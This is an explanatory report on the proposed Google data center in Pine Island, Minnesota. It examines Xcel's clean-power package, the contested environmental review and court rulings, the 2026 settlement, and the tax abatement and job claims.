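Xcel's electricity is already about 70 percent carbon-free, according to Electrek, and its long-term plan keeps the Prairie Island and Monticello nuclear plants open into the 2050s, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission. Nuclear plants can run through calm weeks, but they generally run near full power already, so they cannot produce much more for the data center. In a calm hour, most of the extra electricity would have to come from gas plants, batteries or purchases from other utilities. Coal could also supply some until Xcel closes its last coal units, which it plans to do by the end of 2030, about a year after the data center's line is due.

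Xcel is keeping and adding gas plants for such times. The Department of Commerce listed about 1,200 megawatts of gas capacity in Xcel's recent proposals, some of it from renewed contracts with existing plants at Cannon Falls and Mankato. In April the PUC approved upgrades at Cannon Falls, in the same county as the data center, that would add 45 to 70 megawatts by June 2028. The department finished its analysis seven weeks before Google announced the project, so the upgrade is not evidence that Google needs more gas. Utility Dive reported in May that Xcel planned to build 3,000 megawatts of new gas generation by 2030 across all its states.

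A gas plant that runs only in emergencies burns little fuel, so new gas capacity doesn't necessarily add much to emissions. Batteries can also replace some gas capacity. In Xcel's modeling, adding 500 megawatts of batteries along with the Cannon Falls upgrade reduced the gas turbine capacity the utility would need by 144 megawatts in most years after 2032. A battery that can discharge for 100 hours might replace more, since it could supply power throughout a shortage lasting days.

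Minnesota's 2023 carbon-free electricity law limits how much gas Xcel can use over time. It requires Xcel and similar utilities to generate or buy carbon-free electricity equal to 80 percent of their retail sales in the state by 2030, 90 percent by 2035 and 100 percent by 2040. The PUC may delay or change these deadlines if meeting them would make electricity unreliable or too expensive.

The data center's electricity would count as retail sales, so it would raise the amount of clean power Xcel needs. At full power, a 780-megawatt data center would add about 5.5 million megawatt-hours to that amount in 2030, almost exactly what the new wind and solar farms would produce. The addition would grow to 6.1 million by 2035 and 6.8 million by 2040. Google's package would be enough for 2030 if Xcel could count the clean power as its own, but Xcel would need about 1.3 million megawatt-hours more by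 2040.

Xcel told regulators in December 2025 that its modeled plans would comply with Minnesota's climate law through 2050. But the law compares yearly totals, so Xcel could still run a gas plant on a calm night in 2041 if it supplied enough carbon-free electricity over the rest of the year to make up for it. A data center could therefore comply with the law and still depend on gas at times.

### Would Xcel have built the plants anyway?

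All the calculations so far credit Google with every megawatt in the package. Kobor describes the wind farms as "additional", which can mean either that they would add to what Xcel has today or that Xcel would not have built them without Google. Energy analysts call the second meaning additionality, and only in that sense would the plants count toward meeting the data center's demand.

The PUC had already approved Xcel's long-term plan ten months before Google's announcement. Besides the 3,200 megawatts of wind, the plan included 400 megawatts of solar and 600 of storage. By July 2025 Xcel was acquiring about 1,500 megawatts of that wind, which its later modeling represented as six projects totaling 1,506 megawatts. That total is close to the 1,400 megawatts that Google would fund. This could easily be a coincidence, but the PUC should ask whether any of Google's wind farms are among those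 six projects.

The modeling also added 1,800 megawatts of unspecified wind in 2030 and 2031. Google's projects could replace some of that wind instead of adding to it. In that case, Google would have brought construction forward by a few years, which would help the climate somewhat, but much less than a wind farm that would not otherwise have been built.

If Xcel would have built half of Google's wind anyway, the wind and solar added because of Google would generate about 3 million megawatt-hours a year, or 43 percent of what a 780-megawatt load would use at full power. The rest of the grid would have to supply the other 3.9 million megawatt-hours. In Xcel's modeling, the utility typically sells 2 to 5 million megawatt-hours a year more to the regional market than it buys, so it could meet some of this demand by selling less. Neighboring utilities would then have to get that electricity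 elsewhere, possibly from coal or gas.

Still, there is evidence that Google's money could lead to plants that Xcel would not otherwise build. Benton II, one of the batteries the PUC approved in April, was originally part of a project with 100 megawatts of solar. Xcel dropped the solar because it was too expensive. A customer willing to pay extra for clean power could get a project like that built.

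The iron-air battery is the part of the package that Xcel was least likely to build on its own, because it had already proposed enough conventional batteries to meet its storage target. It is less clear whether Xcel would have built the additional 200 megawatts of solar without Google. Its 2025 proposals already included 768 megawatts of solar, nearly twice the target in its long-term plan, which suggests that it did not need Google to build solar but might not have built 200 megawatts more.

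In October, Xcel announced a five-year, $70 billion plan for all its states, up from $60 billion, with 9,200 megawatts of renewables and 2,300 megawatts of storage, as Penrod (2026) reported in *Xcel Energy rolls out $70B, 5-year capital plan focused on renewables*. Some of the increase may reflect new clean power built for data centers, but a company-wide total doesn't show which projects depend on Google.

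The PUC could settle much of this by asking Xcel for two versions of its plan, one with the data center and its clean energy charge and one without either. The difference between them would show how much wind, solar and gas the data center would add. Xcel would have to remove Google's demand from the second version, because if its earlier forecasts already included a large data center, some of the wind it seemed to be planning anyway may have been for Google.

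### Smaller batteries across the grid

Google's $50 million for Capacity\*Connect would pay for a different kind of storage, small batteries that charge when demand is low and discharge when it is high. These could relieve an overloaded neighborhood line or reduce the need for gas plants at peak times.

The program was controversial before Google became involved. Xcel had proposed it by October 2025, and R Street (2026), a free-market think tank, recommended in comments to the PUC that the commissioners reject it. R Street also suggested changes in case they wanted to continue.

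Google's $50 million contribution for batteries would do almost nothing to cover the data center's electricity use. At an assumed cost of $2 million per megawatt, it would buy 25 megawatts of batteries, an eighth of the 200 megawatts that Xcel has planned. If those batteries could run at full power for four hours, they would hold 100 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 780-megawatt data center for about eight minutes. They could still be useful to the towns where Xcel installs them.

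### The power line and the larger grid

The new power can reach the data center only through the 1.2-mile line from the North Rochester substation. The line would need a strip of land 150 feet wide, with poles 150 to 975 feet apart, and Xcel hopes to start building it in spring 2027. The dispute is over whether the line is part of a larger project, and few people object to the line itself.

Companies have proposed another 765-kilovolt line in the region besides PowerOn Midwest, called Gopher to Badger Link. Overland represents clients in the regulatory cases over both lines, but she wrote to the PUC about the data center on her own behalf. She says people at open houses and PUC meetings repeatedly told her that the data center did not depend on the 765-kilovolt lines and was not a factor in planning them. Then, at one meeting, she learned that a 345-kilovolt line would link a new 765-kilovolt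 substation to North Rochester, where the data center's line begins.

According to *Pine Island 345kV for Skyway Data Ctr* (2026), a post on Overland's blog Legalectric, the line from Pleasant Valley would reach the new substation, just above North Rochester, and then turn south again. Overland told the PUC that "it's all connected."

Overland therefore wants the PUC to study all the projects together as "phased and connected actions". Minnesota's environmental rules treat projects as connected if one would directly cause the other, if one is a prerequisite for the other and is not justified by itself, or if neither is justified by itself. An electrical link does not meet that test, because every line on the grid has one. Overland would have a much stronger case if planning documents showed that the 765-kilovolt lines were worth building only with large data centers connected to the grid.

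She also points out that Xcel's contract filing describes two planned 345-kilovolt lines to the data center, while the permit application covers one. She takes this as a sign that Google will build in phases and need a second line later. A simpler explanation may be that Xcel counted each circuit as a line, since the proposed line would carry two circuits on the same poles. If Xcel does plan another set of poles across Highway 52, residents should know before the PUC approves the first.

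Overland also noticed that the Minnesota Department of Transportation plans to close several highway crossings in the area, including the one at 500th Street where the line would pass, and that Xcel didn't mention this in its application. The closures could complicate construction.

The state requires only one environmental study for the line, an assessment written by the applicants, Xcel and Google's subsidiary. According to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission, the commissioners must add to the assessment if they identify other routes or effects to review after the public meetings. Overland's letter included several that they could consider.

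## Has the environmental impact been properly studied?

The main environmental study of the site is the AUAR, which Pine Island approved in September 2025. No court has decided whether it was adequate, because the October 2026 settlement ended the lawsuit. The city's consultants modeled noise in some detail, but the city published no estimate of electricity demand and gave little explanation for its water and emissions figures. Google and Ryan Companies now have to produce a more detailed study.

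### Minnesota's three forms of review

An environmental assessment worksheet (EAW) is the shortest form of environmental review in Minnesota and gives a basic overview of a project's possible effects, according to the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Data centers* page. Officials use it to decide whether the project needs an environmental impact statement (EIS), which describes the project in detail, analyzes its significant effects, compares alternatives and explores ways to reduce the harm.

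An Alternative Urban Areawide Review (AUAR) examines an area rather than a single project. Minnesota introduced it in 1988 as a faster substitute for an Environmental Assessment Worksheet (EAW) or an Environmental Impact Statement (EIS). It covers much the same topics as an EAW, but the rules require a level of analysis comparable to an EIS and a plan for reducing environmental effects. Later projects in the area need no EAW or EIS if they fit the AUAR's assumptions and follow the plan.

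This works well for a district of houses and shops, because a city can predict their effects without knowing who will move in. A data center's effects depend much more on its design. Two data centers of the same size can use very different amounts of water and power, depending on how the operator cools them and how densely it packs the computers. Under state guidance, cities should study the worst case when they don't know the design, but they need some idea of the design to identify the worst case.

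The rules are stricter when an AUAR covers a "large specific project", meaning one that would need an EIS on its own or that takes up at least half the area. The city must then publish a description of that project and let the public suggest alternatives before the study begins.

An AUAR also cannot replace every kind of review. A data center needs a separate review if, for example, its on-site power generation, air pollution or water withdrawals exceed certain thresholds, according to the Minnesota Environmental Quality Board's *Frequently asked questions for large or hyperscale projects*. When the developer keeps the design secret, the public can't tell whether the project exceeds those thresholds.

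### How Google's name stayed out of the review

City officials were discussing a possible data center by January 2024, according to the Goodhue County District Court's *Order and Memorandum Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the ruling that stopped construction. In November 2024, city administrator Elizabeth Howard signed a nondisclosure agreement with Ryan Companies, which was acting for an unnamed client. Under its terms, the client could enforce the agreement itself.

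In February 2025 Ryan emailed the city talking points that described a campus for "a single client, a US founded and headquartered Fortune 200 Company". On 4 March the city issued its project description for the environmental review, which mentioned no such client. The description had two scenarios. One included light industry and gave about 105 acres to a "technology center", and the other gave it 440 acres. The city said a technology center would consist mainly of data centers and similar facilities, and it defined data centers in general terms.

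Emails from May 2025 refer to the client by the code name "Skyway" and discuss its approval of the draft AUAR, which the public had not yet had a chance to comment on. The council approved the final version on 16 September 2025, more than five months before Google's name became public.

Reporters had little success finding out sooner. A state agency took almost four months to answer one records request, then released an invitation and a brief email about a private meeting, according to the Star Tribune's *Secrecy surrounds possible plans for gigantic data center in southeastern Minnesota*. After Google's announcement, a staff member at the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy said the group had learned more from the company's press release than from the environmental review.

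Howard defended the nondisclosure agreement as necessary for the talks. That explains why the city left out Google's name, but it is a weaker explanation for leaving out the design. The city could have described an air-cooled data center, including its power demand and number of generators, without naming its owner. Under the state's rules, a city can also require a developer to hand over confidential data and use it in the study, as long as the published documents leave it out. Residents would still have had less to check, but the city would have studied the building that Google wanted.

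### Water

In the AUAR, the city estimated that the fully developed site would use up to 55.7 million gallons of water a year, none of it for cooling, according to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *Complaint* (2025). Pine Island now uses 110 million gallons a year, so this would be an increase of about half. Irrigation would account for 6.8 million gallons, and the AUAR did not explain the rest.

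MCEA complained that the city had not named the aquifer that would supply the water, tested it, or studied the effect on other wells. The city reasoned that the new demand would fit within its existing state permit and was already included in its forecast of needing 278 million gallons a year by 2045.

Those two statements are hard to reconcile. MCEA says the project would bring the city's total almost exactly to its permitted limit, which implies a limit of about 166 million gallons. If so, and if the project used all the water estimated for it, the permit would leave no room for other growth, and the city would need permission to pump much more water well before 2045.

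The AUAR's water estimate is also far higher than Google's plan suggests. The data center would be air-cooled, and the company expects only domestic water use, according to Construction Owners' *Google data center coming to Pine Island*. If 100 employees each used 20 gallons a day, they would use about 730,000 gallons a year. The AUAR's estimate, excluding irrigation, is 48.9 million gallons a year, enough for about 1,700 residents at the city's current average.

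The consultants may have applied a standard allowance to the whole site, including buildings that Google has not proposed. In that case, the data center would probably use a small fraction of the estimate. But MCEA argues that a data center could use the full 55.7 million gallons for any purpose and still claim to fit the approved AUAR. A binding limit based on Google's design would prevent that.

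Air cooling generally takes more electricity than cooling by evaporation, so a good study would consider water, power and noise together.

In 2025 the Minnesota legislature added a provision on data centers to the state's water law. The state's Environmental Quality Board says only that the provision creates an evaluation for some data centers before they apply for a permit. The Department of Natural Resources, which handles water permits, also urges developers of water-cooled data centers to contact it before choosing a site. These steps may make little difference in Pine Island, because Google plans to cool the data center with air and the city says the project needs no new water permit.

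Ryan Companies noted in its zoning application that the site may have karst, which is rock with cracks and sinkholes that let surface water reach groundwater quickly. Partly for that reason, the company's stormwater ponds would release water elsewhere instead of letting it soak into the ground. Karst would also make a spill of generator fuel more dangerous to wells, even if the data center used very little water.

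### Electricity, emissions and backup generators

The AUAR did not disclose how much electricity the project would use, according to MCEA. But the city estimated that greenhouse gas emissions could reach 3,429,807 tons a year, and Ryan Companies says the consultants based their assumptions on data from Xcel. The consultants would almost certainly have had to assume some amount of electricity use to calculate the emissions.

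A rough calculation shows how much electricity the city may have assumed the data center would use. If nearly all the emissions came from grid power that produced 1,000 pounds of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour, the data center would use about 6.9 million megawatt-hours a year. That is an average of 780 megawatts, which matches one of the published demand figures. With cleaner power, at 500 pounds per megawatt-hour, the same emissions would imply an average of about 1,570 megawatts. If the city had published its assumption, residents would have had an official estimate of the project's size a year before the lawsuit ended.

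MCEA compares the data center's emissions to those of about eight gas power plants. This is a fair description of the city's upper estimate, but the city made that estimate before Google announced its wind, solar and battery package. Actual emissions could be much lower, depending on how much of that package Xcel would have built anyway.

The city left the number of backup generators and their fuel to the final design, even though it had included the generators in its emissions estimate. Those details could determine whether an Alternative Urban Areawide Review (AUAR) was legally allowed, because a project with enough on-site generation requires a different form of review. Large backup systems also need approval from the Public Utilities Commission, according to a presentation by Minnesota Business First Stop (2026), a state office that guides companies through permitting.

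In its complaint, MCEA warned about air pollution, citing a data center in Memphis powered by 35 gas turbines. That comparison is weak for Pine Island, where Xcel would supply the power and the diesel generators would run mainly during tests and outages. Their exhaust could still affect people in the nearest homes, but estimating how much would require the generator details that the city left out.

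### Noise and light

The city studied noise more thoroughly than any other subject. Its consultants recorded existing sound at three places for 26 hours in April 2025. They then used modeling software to predict the noise at nine nearby locations, according to the City of Pine Island's *Project Skyway Final Alternative Urban Areawide Review*.

The table gives median sound levels in A-weighted decibels (dBA), a unit that roughly reflects how loud people find a sound. The noise exceeds the median level for a total of 30 minutes in an hour.

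| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| State limit at homes | 60 | 50 |
| Existing sound at the three sites | 50–62 | 48–57 |
| Predicted noise, technology center only | 29–50 | 29–49 |
| Predicted noise, mixed with light industry | 30–58 | 24–47 |

The city concluded that both versions of the project would comply with noise limits, and that neighbors would hear the site at times, but not much above the existing sound. The technology center's noise would be well below the limit during the day, but at night the loudest level predicted at any home is only one decibel below it.

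That margin is thin for a model based on standard equipment rather than Google's. Doubling the number of identical machines adds about three decibels, so roughly a quarter more cooling equipment than the consultants assumed would eliminate the margin. Quieter machines or sound barriers could widen it. The consultants recommended a new noise assessment at a later design stage.

The predicted levels compared with the limit also include only the project's noise. Noise at two of the three monitoring sites was already above the nighttime limit, probably because of traffic on Highway 52. At the quietest site, the existing nighttime level was 48 dBA. If a house there received the highest predicted level, 49 dBA, the combined level would be about 51.5 dBA.

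The state noise limit uses the dBA scale, which gives little weight to low-frequency sound. A data center could meet the limit and still produce a low hum that people notice indoors, so residents who worry about this have another reason to want more study.

The consultants did not model a power outage, when all the generators would run at once. The city acknowledged that this would be louder but expected it to be brief. Ryan asked to exempt generator testing from the noise limits, even though the daytime model included testing and still predicted compliance. Ryan may have wanted leeway in case the final equipment was louder than modeled.

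MCEA overstated its criticism of the noise study. It put the predicted range at 24 to 70 dBA, but the highest prediction in the city's tables is 61 dBA. It also objected that the city gave no detail on how it chose the numbers, although the noise chapter names the software and describes several assumptions. However, the chapter does not list the number, size or loudness of the machines, which an outside expert would need to check the result.

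The city did much less to study light. According to MCEA, the AUAR mentioned that lighting could affect wildlife and neighbors but did not analyze how a three-million-square-foot development would look at night. Ryan Companies' zoning application proposed downward-facing lights on poles no taller than 40 feet, with less than half a foot-candle at the property line. (One foot-candle is about the light a candle casts on a surface a foot away.) Those limits would keep direct light off neighboring land, but they don't show how bright the site would look from a house overlooking it.

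### MCEA's claims and the defense

The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA) sued the city and Ryan on 16 October 2025, a month after the council approved the AUAR. MCEA's *Pine Island Data Center Environmental Study Appealed* (2025) called it the fourth lawsuit in the state over the review of a data center. MCEA claimed that the city had described the project too vaguely, analyzed its effects too superficially, and adopted a mitigation plan without real commitments.

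The city had apparently accepted that the stricter rules for a large specific project applied. The council cited them when it ordered the study, and *Environmental review project notices* (2025), a state bulletin, listed Project Skyway as a "Large AUAR". The city also held the early comment period that those rules require, but in MCEA's view the description was too vague to give the public a specific project to comment on. In court, the city and Ryan argued that the stricter procedures had not been necessary.

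To show how shallow the analysis was, MCEA compared the AUAR's one page on water supply with the 2015 environmental study of a proposed mine, which modeled how groundwater and pollutants would move. A mine poses much greater risks to groundwater than an air-cooled data center, so Pine Island did not need a study on that scale. But a test of the aquifer would have been reasonable for a project that might raise the city's water use by half.

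MCEA also faulted the city for not considering the combined effects of the many data centers proposed in Minnesota. A small city could not easily study the whole state's grid, but it could have used public estimates of the demand from other projects.

The complaint about the mitigation plan is the easiest to check because it depends on the plan's wording. The developer would control dust with best practices that "may include" watering. The city would "consider" or "encourage" various steps to reduce greenhouse gases. State guidance requires a commitment, "more than just a list of ways to reduce impacts". The city made a firmer promise on noise, saying the site design would include whatever measures were needed to meet state limits, but it did not choose any.

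The city and Ryan replied that the AUAR had taken months to prepare and contained extensive specialized information. The city added that MCEA had to show that the evidence did not support the city's decision, not just that someone else could have reached a different conclusion. Under this demanding standard, the city could have won at trial.

Ryan Companies said in its zoning application that it would compare the first phase with the AUAR when it applied for a building permit, and it acknowledged that a project that differed "materially" from the AUAR might need more review. This safeguard is sensible if the AUAR contains clear assumptions. Without a figure for power demand or a number of generators, it would be hard to show that Google's design differed from what the city had studied.

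### Why the judge let the project continue in December 2025

In December 2025 MCEA saw what looked like the start of work on the site and asked for a temporary restraining order to stop the project while the lawsuit continued. Judge Patrick Biren denied the request on 29 December in the Goodhue County District Court's *Order and Memorandum Denying Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025).

Anyone who asks for such an order in Minnesota must first show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later ruling or payment could not undo. MCEA could not show this yet. Ryan's lawyer had told the court that the company would take no more soil samples until the spring thaw and would not begin construction before July 2026, so the risk that construction would get ahead of the environmental review was still speculative.

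The judge then weighed five factors that Minnesota courts have used since a 1965 case, *Dahlberg Bros. v. Ford Motor Co.* Four favored neither side. The fifth, the balance of harm, favored Ryan, which estimated that a delay could cost it $5 million. Biren could not tell who was likely to win because the court did not yet have the full record of the city's review. He left MCEA free to ask again if it learned new facts.

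### What had changed by May 2026

MCEA did ask again, and on 22 May Biren ordered Ryan to stop all construction and preparation on the site.

| | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreparable harm | Not shown | Shown |
| Earlier relationship between the parties | Neutral | Neutral |
| Balance of harm | Against stopping work | For stopping work |
| Chance of winning | Neutral | For stopping work |
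| Public policy | Neutral | For stopping work |
| Burden on the court | Neutral | For stopping work |

The simplest change was that construction was now only weeks away. The city had granted Ryan a conditional use permit in January, and work was due to start in July. Once it began, the court might have had to dismiss MCEA's case as moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer make a difference. Ryan still estimated that a delay would cost $5 million or more, but the judge now considered the harm to MCEA greater.

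MCEA also had better evidence, because in February the city had released the nondisclosure agreement, the talking points about a single client, and the emails about that client approving the draft AUAR. MCEA argued that the two scenarios were a pretext and that Ryan had intended a specific large project from the start. Biren also observed that the AUAR gave only a "generic, dictionary definition" of a data center.

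One state law bars construction before environmental review is complete, and another favors quick decisions on land use permits. In December these had offset each other in weighing public policy. In May the judge also considered the state's public records law, which the city had not fully followed, and this made the public policy factor favor MCEA. He thought stopping work would be less trouble for the court than letting the project proceed in stages during the lawsuit. Ryan had warned that the court would become a construction overseer, but the judge called this "clearly hyperbole" because there would be no construction to oversee.

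In its order, the Goodhue County District Court found that MCEA had shown "possible success", but it did not find the AUAR inadequate. At this stage, even a doubtful case can be enough. In her summary of the case, Anderson, MCEA's supervising attorney, described the court's finding as a likelihood of success, which is stronger than what the judge wrote.

Ryan wanted MCEA to post a $5 million bond to cover Ryan's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. Biren set the bond at $2,000, the minimum, partly because the city's handling of the records had helped make the order necessary.

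The same day, he refused to grant summary judgment to the city and Ryan, which would have ended the case in their favor without a trial. MCEA had not received all the records it needed to respond. The two sides also disagreed about an important fact, whether Project Skyway had been a large specific project from the start.

### The missing public records

MCEA requested the city's documents on Project Skyway on 6 October 2025, ten days before it sued. The city released them in three batches in February 2026, the last of them the day before Google's name became public. Some of the emails contained links that MCEA could not open. The group reported this to the city on 3 March and had received no response by 20 March.

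At a hearing in April, the city argued that it did not have to provide the linked documents because Stantec, a consulting firm, maintained the links. The city said Stantec worked with Ryan Companies and was not the city's agent. But Ryan wrote in its zoning application that it and the city had both engaged Stantec to carry out the AUAR.

Biren reasoned that the city must have received the documents if emails it had released contained links to them. That is debatable, because receiving a link is not quite the same as receiving a file, and he acknowledged that the record did not show exactly whose emails they were. His other criticism is harder to answer, because Minnesota law requires a government body that withholds records to cite the legal basis, in writing if the requester asks, and the city did not claim to have done so. For the purposes of the motions, he assumed that MCEA was entitled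 to more records.

The city also argued that the public records request had nothing to do with the lawsuit, because in this type of case a court reviews only the record behind the city's decision. The judge disagreed. Most, if not all, of the evidence for a single large project had come from that request. If he had considered only the AUAR and its supporting file, MCEA would have had little chance of proving that the city had left something out.

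### Rulings on other data centers

Two rulings in other cases came soon after the May order. On 27 May, another judge in the same judicial district upheld an AUAR in Lakeville, according to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *Court Rules Environmental Review Adequate in Lakeville Development* (2026). The data center proposal there had become inactive, so the ruling has little bearing on a project like Pine Island's. But Anderson reported that the judge warned that the city's effort to avoid studying data centers "very well may limit the future applicability of this AUAR". By that reasoning, even if Pine Island's AUAR had survived the lawsuit, it might not have covered Google's data center.

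On 8 June the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled against the city of Faribault, which had used an EAW. Faribault had assumed that a data center would use no more electricity than a typical warehouse, although it might need as much each day as the city of St. Cloud, according to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA). Pine Island probably did not make that mistake, since its emissions estimate is far too high for warehouses. But MCEA's other complaints in Faribault, about generators, noise and the combined effects of several data centers, were much like its complaints in Pine Island. The decision came from a higher court and probably made Ryan and Pine Island more willing to settle.

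### The settlement

The October 2026 settlement bars construction until the city and the MPCA both approve a mitigation plan, after a public comment period. The plan must be based on a detailed analysis of water use, energy use, noise and light that Google and Ryan must prepare with the MPCA, according to MPR News' *Proposed Pine Island Google data center to get new environmental review* (2026).

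MCEA gave up its request that the court reverse the city's approval of the AUAR, and the city's earlier approvals remain in force. In return, it got a study led by an agency with more expertise than a city of 4,000 people, and a bar on construction that doesn't depend on MCEA winning at trial.

The settlement gives the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency an unusual role. The agency normally reviews a project's effects and issues permits, and it says of data centers on its website, "We do not decide whether a project is built." In Pine Island, however, it could block the data center by rejecting the mitigation plan. The agency has already shown some willingness to criticize, having called the air quality analysis in Faribault "deficient", according to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy.

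The settlement's four subjects cover most of the gaps in the AUAR, but MPR News does not list air pollution from generators, risks to groundwater quality, or the combined effects of several data centers among them. It also doesn't mention a comparison of alternatives, which an EIS would include. The MPCA could still examine some of these, for example by treating generator exhaust as part of the project's energy use.

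The new study's value will also depend on whether it covers the whole site or only Google's first buildings. The Minnesota Environmental Quality Board says officials must consider the stages of a single project together. Even the first phase would disturb land beyond its buildings, because Ryan plans to move soil from the northern half of the site to the southern half.

### Where the new review stands

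No analysis, draft mitigation plan or comment dates had appeared by early December 2026, about five weeks after the settlement. Hermantown expected to need about seven months to update the AUAR for Google's other Minnesota data center, according to Anderson. At that pace, the Pine Island study would be finished around the end of May 2027, though the MPCA may work faster or slower than a city.

Residents may finally get an official figure for the data center's electricity demand, but the settlement does not guarantee it. Xcel treats much of this information as a trade secret in the electricity case. State rules could require the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency to leave Google's confidential figures out of the published study, even if the agency used them to judge the project.

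## Do the tax revenue and jobs outweigh the public costs?

For Pine Island's own budget, the benefits probably outweigh the costs if Google builds, because the city would pay rebates only out of new taxes and would keep part of them. The data center would create few permanent jobs for an investment of at least $700 million, and many of the workers may live elsewhere. The largest public cost probably falls on the state, which charges no sales tax on the computers inside a large data center.

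### How the abatement works

Pine Island would rebate part of its share of the property tax, while the county and the school district would keep theirs. The school district declined in writing to join the abatement, but the county could still grant its own.

Under the draft agreement that Pine Island published before its February vote, the city keeps the tax the land already yields, plus the first $500,000 a year of new city tax. It rebates 85 percent of the rest. If the southern half of the site brought in $2 million a year in new city tax, the city would rebate $1.275 million and keep $725,000.

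Each half of the site gets 20 years of rebates. The northern half's rebates can start up to eight years after the southern half's, so the whole arrangement can last 28 years.

The City of Pine Island's *Summary Business Subsidy* estimated the abatement at $36,578,343, which press reports round to $36 million. On 4 February 2026 the city administrator, Elizabeth Howard, recommended making that estimate a cap and that the city keep the first $500,000 for each half of the site, rather than only once. The council agreed 5–0, according to the minutes in the City of Pine Island's *Special Council Meeting* (2026). Seven people spoke at the 15-minute public hearing. They could not have learned from the draft who would get the money, because it left the name of the recipient's parent company blank.

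The yearly limit on rebates might matter more than the total. Rebates in any year can't exceed 8.5 percent of the city's net tax capacity, a measure of its tax base that counts roughly 1 percent of a home's value and 2 percent of most commercial property's value. To return $1.275 million in a year, Pine Island would need a tax capacity of $15 million, the equivalent of about $1.5 billion in homes. A city of 4,000 people would reach that only with a lot of new commercial property, so the limit could reduce the rebates and leave the city with more money.

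The city's financial adviser, Mike Bubany, told the council that the tax rate would stay the same even though the levy, the total the city collects, would rise. This is plausible because the data center would enlarge the tax base that the levy is spread over. His forecast also suggests that homeowners should not expect a lower city tax rate and would benefit instead from whatever the city did with the extra money.

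### What the $131 million counts

Hoodline's *Google's Pine Island Data Hub Deal Sparks Big Money And Bigger Backlash* (2026), an AI-assisted news article, reports that the city would "still collect" about $131 million in new property taxes over the life of the abatement. This is the largest figure in the debate and the least certain. Neither the city's subsidy summary nor the minutes include it.

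The phrase "still collect" suggests that the $131 million is what remains after the rebates, which would put the total before rebates at about $168 million. If $131 million is the total before rebates, about $94 million would remain. Over 28 years, $131 million averages $4.7 million a year.

The formula gives some reason to doubt that all of the $131 million is city tax. Suppose the city collected that much before rebates during the two 20-year periods. It would keep $20 million off the top, and 85 percent of the remaining $111 million would be $94 million, more than two and a half times the cap. Either the limits would cut the rebates deeply, or the $131 million includes taxes for the county and the school district. The second explanation fits better with the announcement in which the City of Pine Island promised only "tens of millions of dollars in new property tax revenue".

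Nobody has guaranteed any of these amounts. The draft agreement sets no minimum value for the buildings, and the companies may appeal their assessments. A successful appeal would hurt a small city more than a large one because a single property would make up so much of the small city's tax base. Minnesota also gives more aid to cities with weak tax bases, so Pine Island could lose some state aid as its tax base grew.

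### Permanent and construction jobs

The promise of about 100 permanent jobs is much larger than the requirement. To keep receiving rebates, the operator must create 38 full-time jobs that pay at least $31 an hour (about $64,000 a year) within two years of opening the first building. Jobs with contractors count toward this requirement. Each later stage has a target of 30 to 36 more jobs, for a total of 290 if all nine stages are built.

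*Economic Impacts of a Data Center* (Opatz, 2026), a University of Minnesota Extension forecast for the city, also uses the figure of 100 employees. Opatz assumed that number, along with $700 million of construction over two years, to estimate how much other business the jobs and construction would create. The forecast therefore can't confirm that Google will hire 100 people.

Its estimate of how many jobs Pine Island would gain depends on where the 100 workers live. If all of them lived in the city, it would gain about 235 jobs, counting those at suppliers and local shops. If half did, the total would be 85, and if a quarter did, 40. Nearby Rochester has far more housing, so the lower estimates seem more likely.

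Published figures for construction jobs range from about 500 to 700. The Rochester chamber's president cited the higher figure in MPR News' *Rochester business group backs Google's controversial Pine Island data center* (2026). Opatz estimated 640 to 755 jobs, with fewer if more of the budget went to mechanical, electrical and plumbing work. Wages in his estimate average about $102,000 per job. Such forecasts usually count one year of work as one job, so 700 jobs may mean about 350 people on the site each year for two years.

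### The cost per job

Dividing $36 million by 100 permanent jobs gives $360,000 each. The answer changes a great deal with the number of jobs.

| Jobs counted | Maximum rebate per job |
|---|---|
| 38 required at the first stage | $963,000 |
| 100 promised | $366,000 |
| 290 targeted for all nine stages | $126,000 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the $36.6 million covers the whole site. If Google built only the first stage, it would create fewer jobs but also receive less in rebates.

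All three figures overstate the cost in some ways. The city would pay over decades, and $36.6 million spread evenly over 28 years is worth about $22 million today at a 4 percent discount rate. The operator would also pay the city and the schools a total of about $27.5 million. Subtracting that from the $36.6 million leaves a net cost of $9.1 million, or $91,000 for each of 100 jobs. The cost-per-job ratio also excludes construction work and the taxes the city keeps.

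But it leaves out the state's sales-tax exemption too, which could easily be worth more than everything else in the calculation.

### School money and infrastructure

The city announced a $25 million Panther Program for the schools over 20 years, and MPR News later reported the amount as $24 million. The draft agreement spreads the money over 28 years. It provides $750,000 in two early payments, then annual payments that start at $500,000 and rise by $25,000 each year. The total is $24.2 million, but only $15.5 million would arrive by the end of year 20. Google may have since agreed to pay faster, or the city may have described the same payments loosely.

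The school payments also depend on state tax policy. If Minnesota ended the sales-tax exemption, or changed it so the project no longer qualified, the district would get $500,000 a year for at most four more years. If that happened after year ten, the schools would lose about $15 million. The district therefore has a financial interest in keeping an exemption that costs the state money.

The city itself would receive $50,000 in the first year, rising by $5,000 a year, for a total of $3.29 million over 28 years. It could spend this however it liked.

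Google and Ryan Companies would pay for infrastructure worth more than $20 million. The data center needs most of it, and the city would presumably have to maintain the public roads and pipes afterward. It should therefore not count as a $20 million gift to the town, even if it opens nearby land to development.

### The state's sales-tax exemption

Minnesota's sales tax is 6.875 percent, but a qualifying data center doesn't pay it on computers and software. In May 2025 lawmakers and Governor Tim Walz said they would reduce the tax breaks for data centers, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Amazon suspends Minnesota data center* (2025). The law passed that June ended the exemption for electricity but kept the one for equipment, and extended it to as long as 35 years for the largest projects.

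The state loses about $69 million in sales tax on each $1 billion of exempt equipment that the company would have bought in Minnesota anyway. At that rate, exempting $532 million of equipment would cost as much as Pine Island's entire abatement. A data center drawing hundreds of megawatts would probably hold several times that much equipment, and Google would replace the computers every few years.

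The loss comes out of the state budget, and fewer than one in a thousand Minnesotans live in Pine Island, so a deal can benefit the town even if it hurts the state overall.

Ending the sales tax exemption for electricity recovers some of the money. At the illustrative rates used earlier for Google's contract, a 780-megawatt data center at full power would owe about $321 million a year for electricity before fuel charges, and the sales tax on that would be $22 million.

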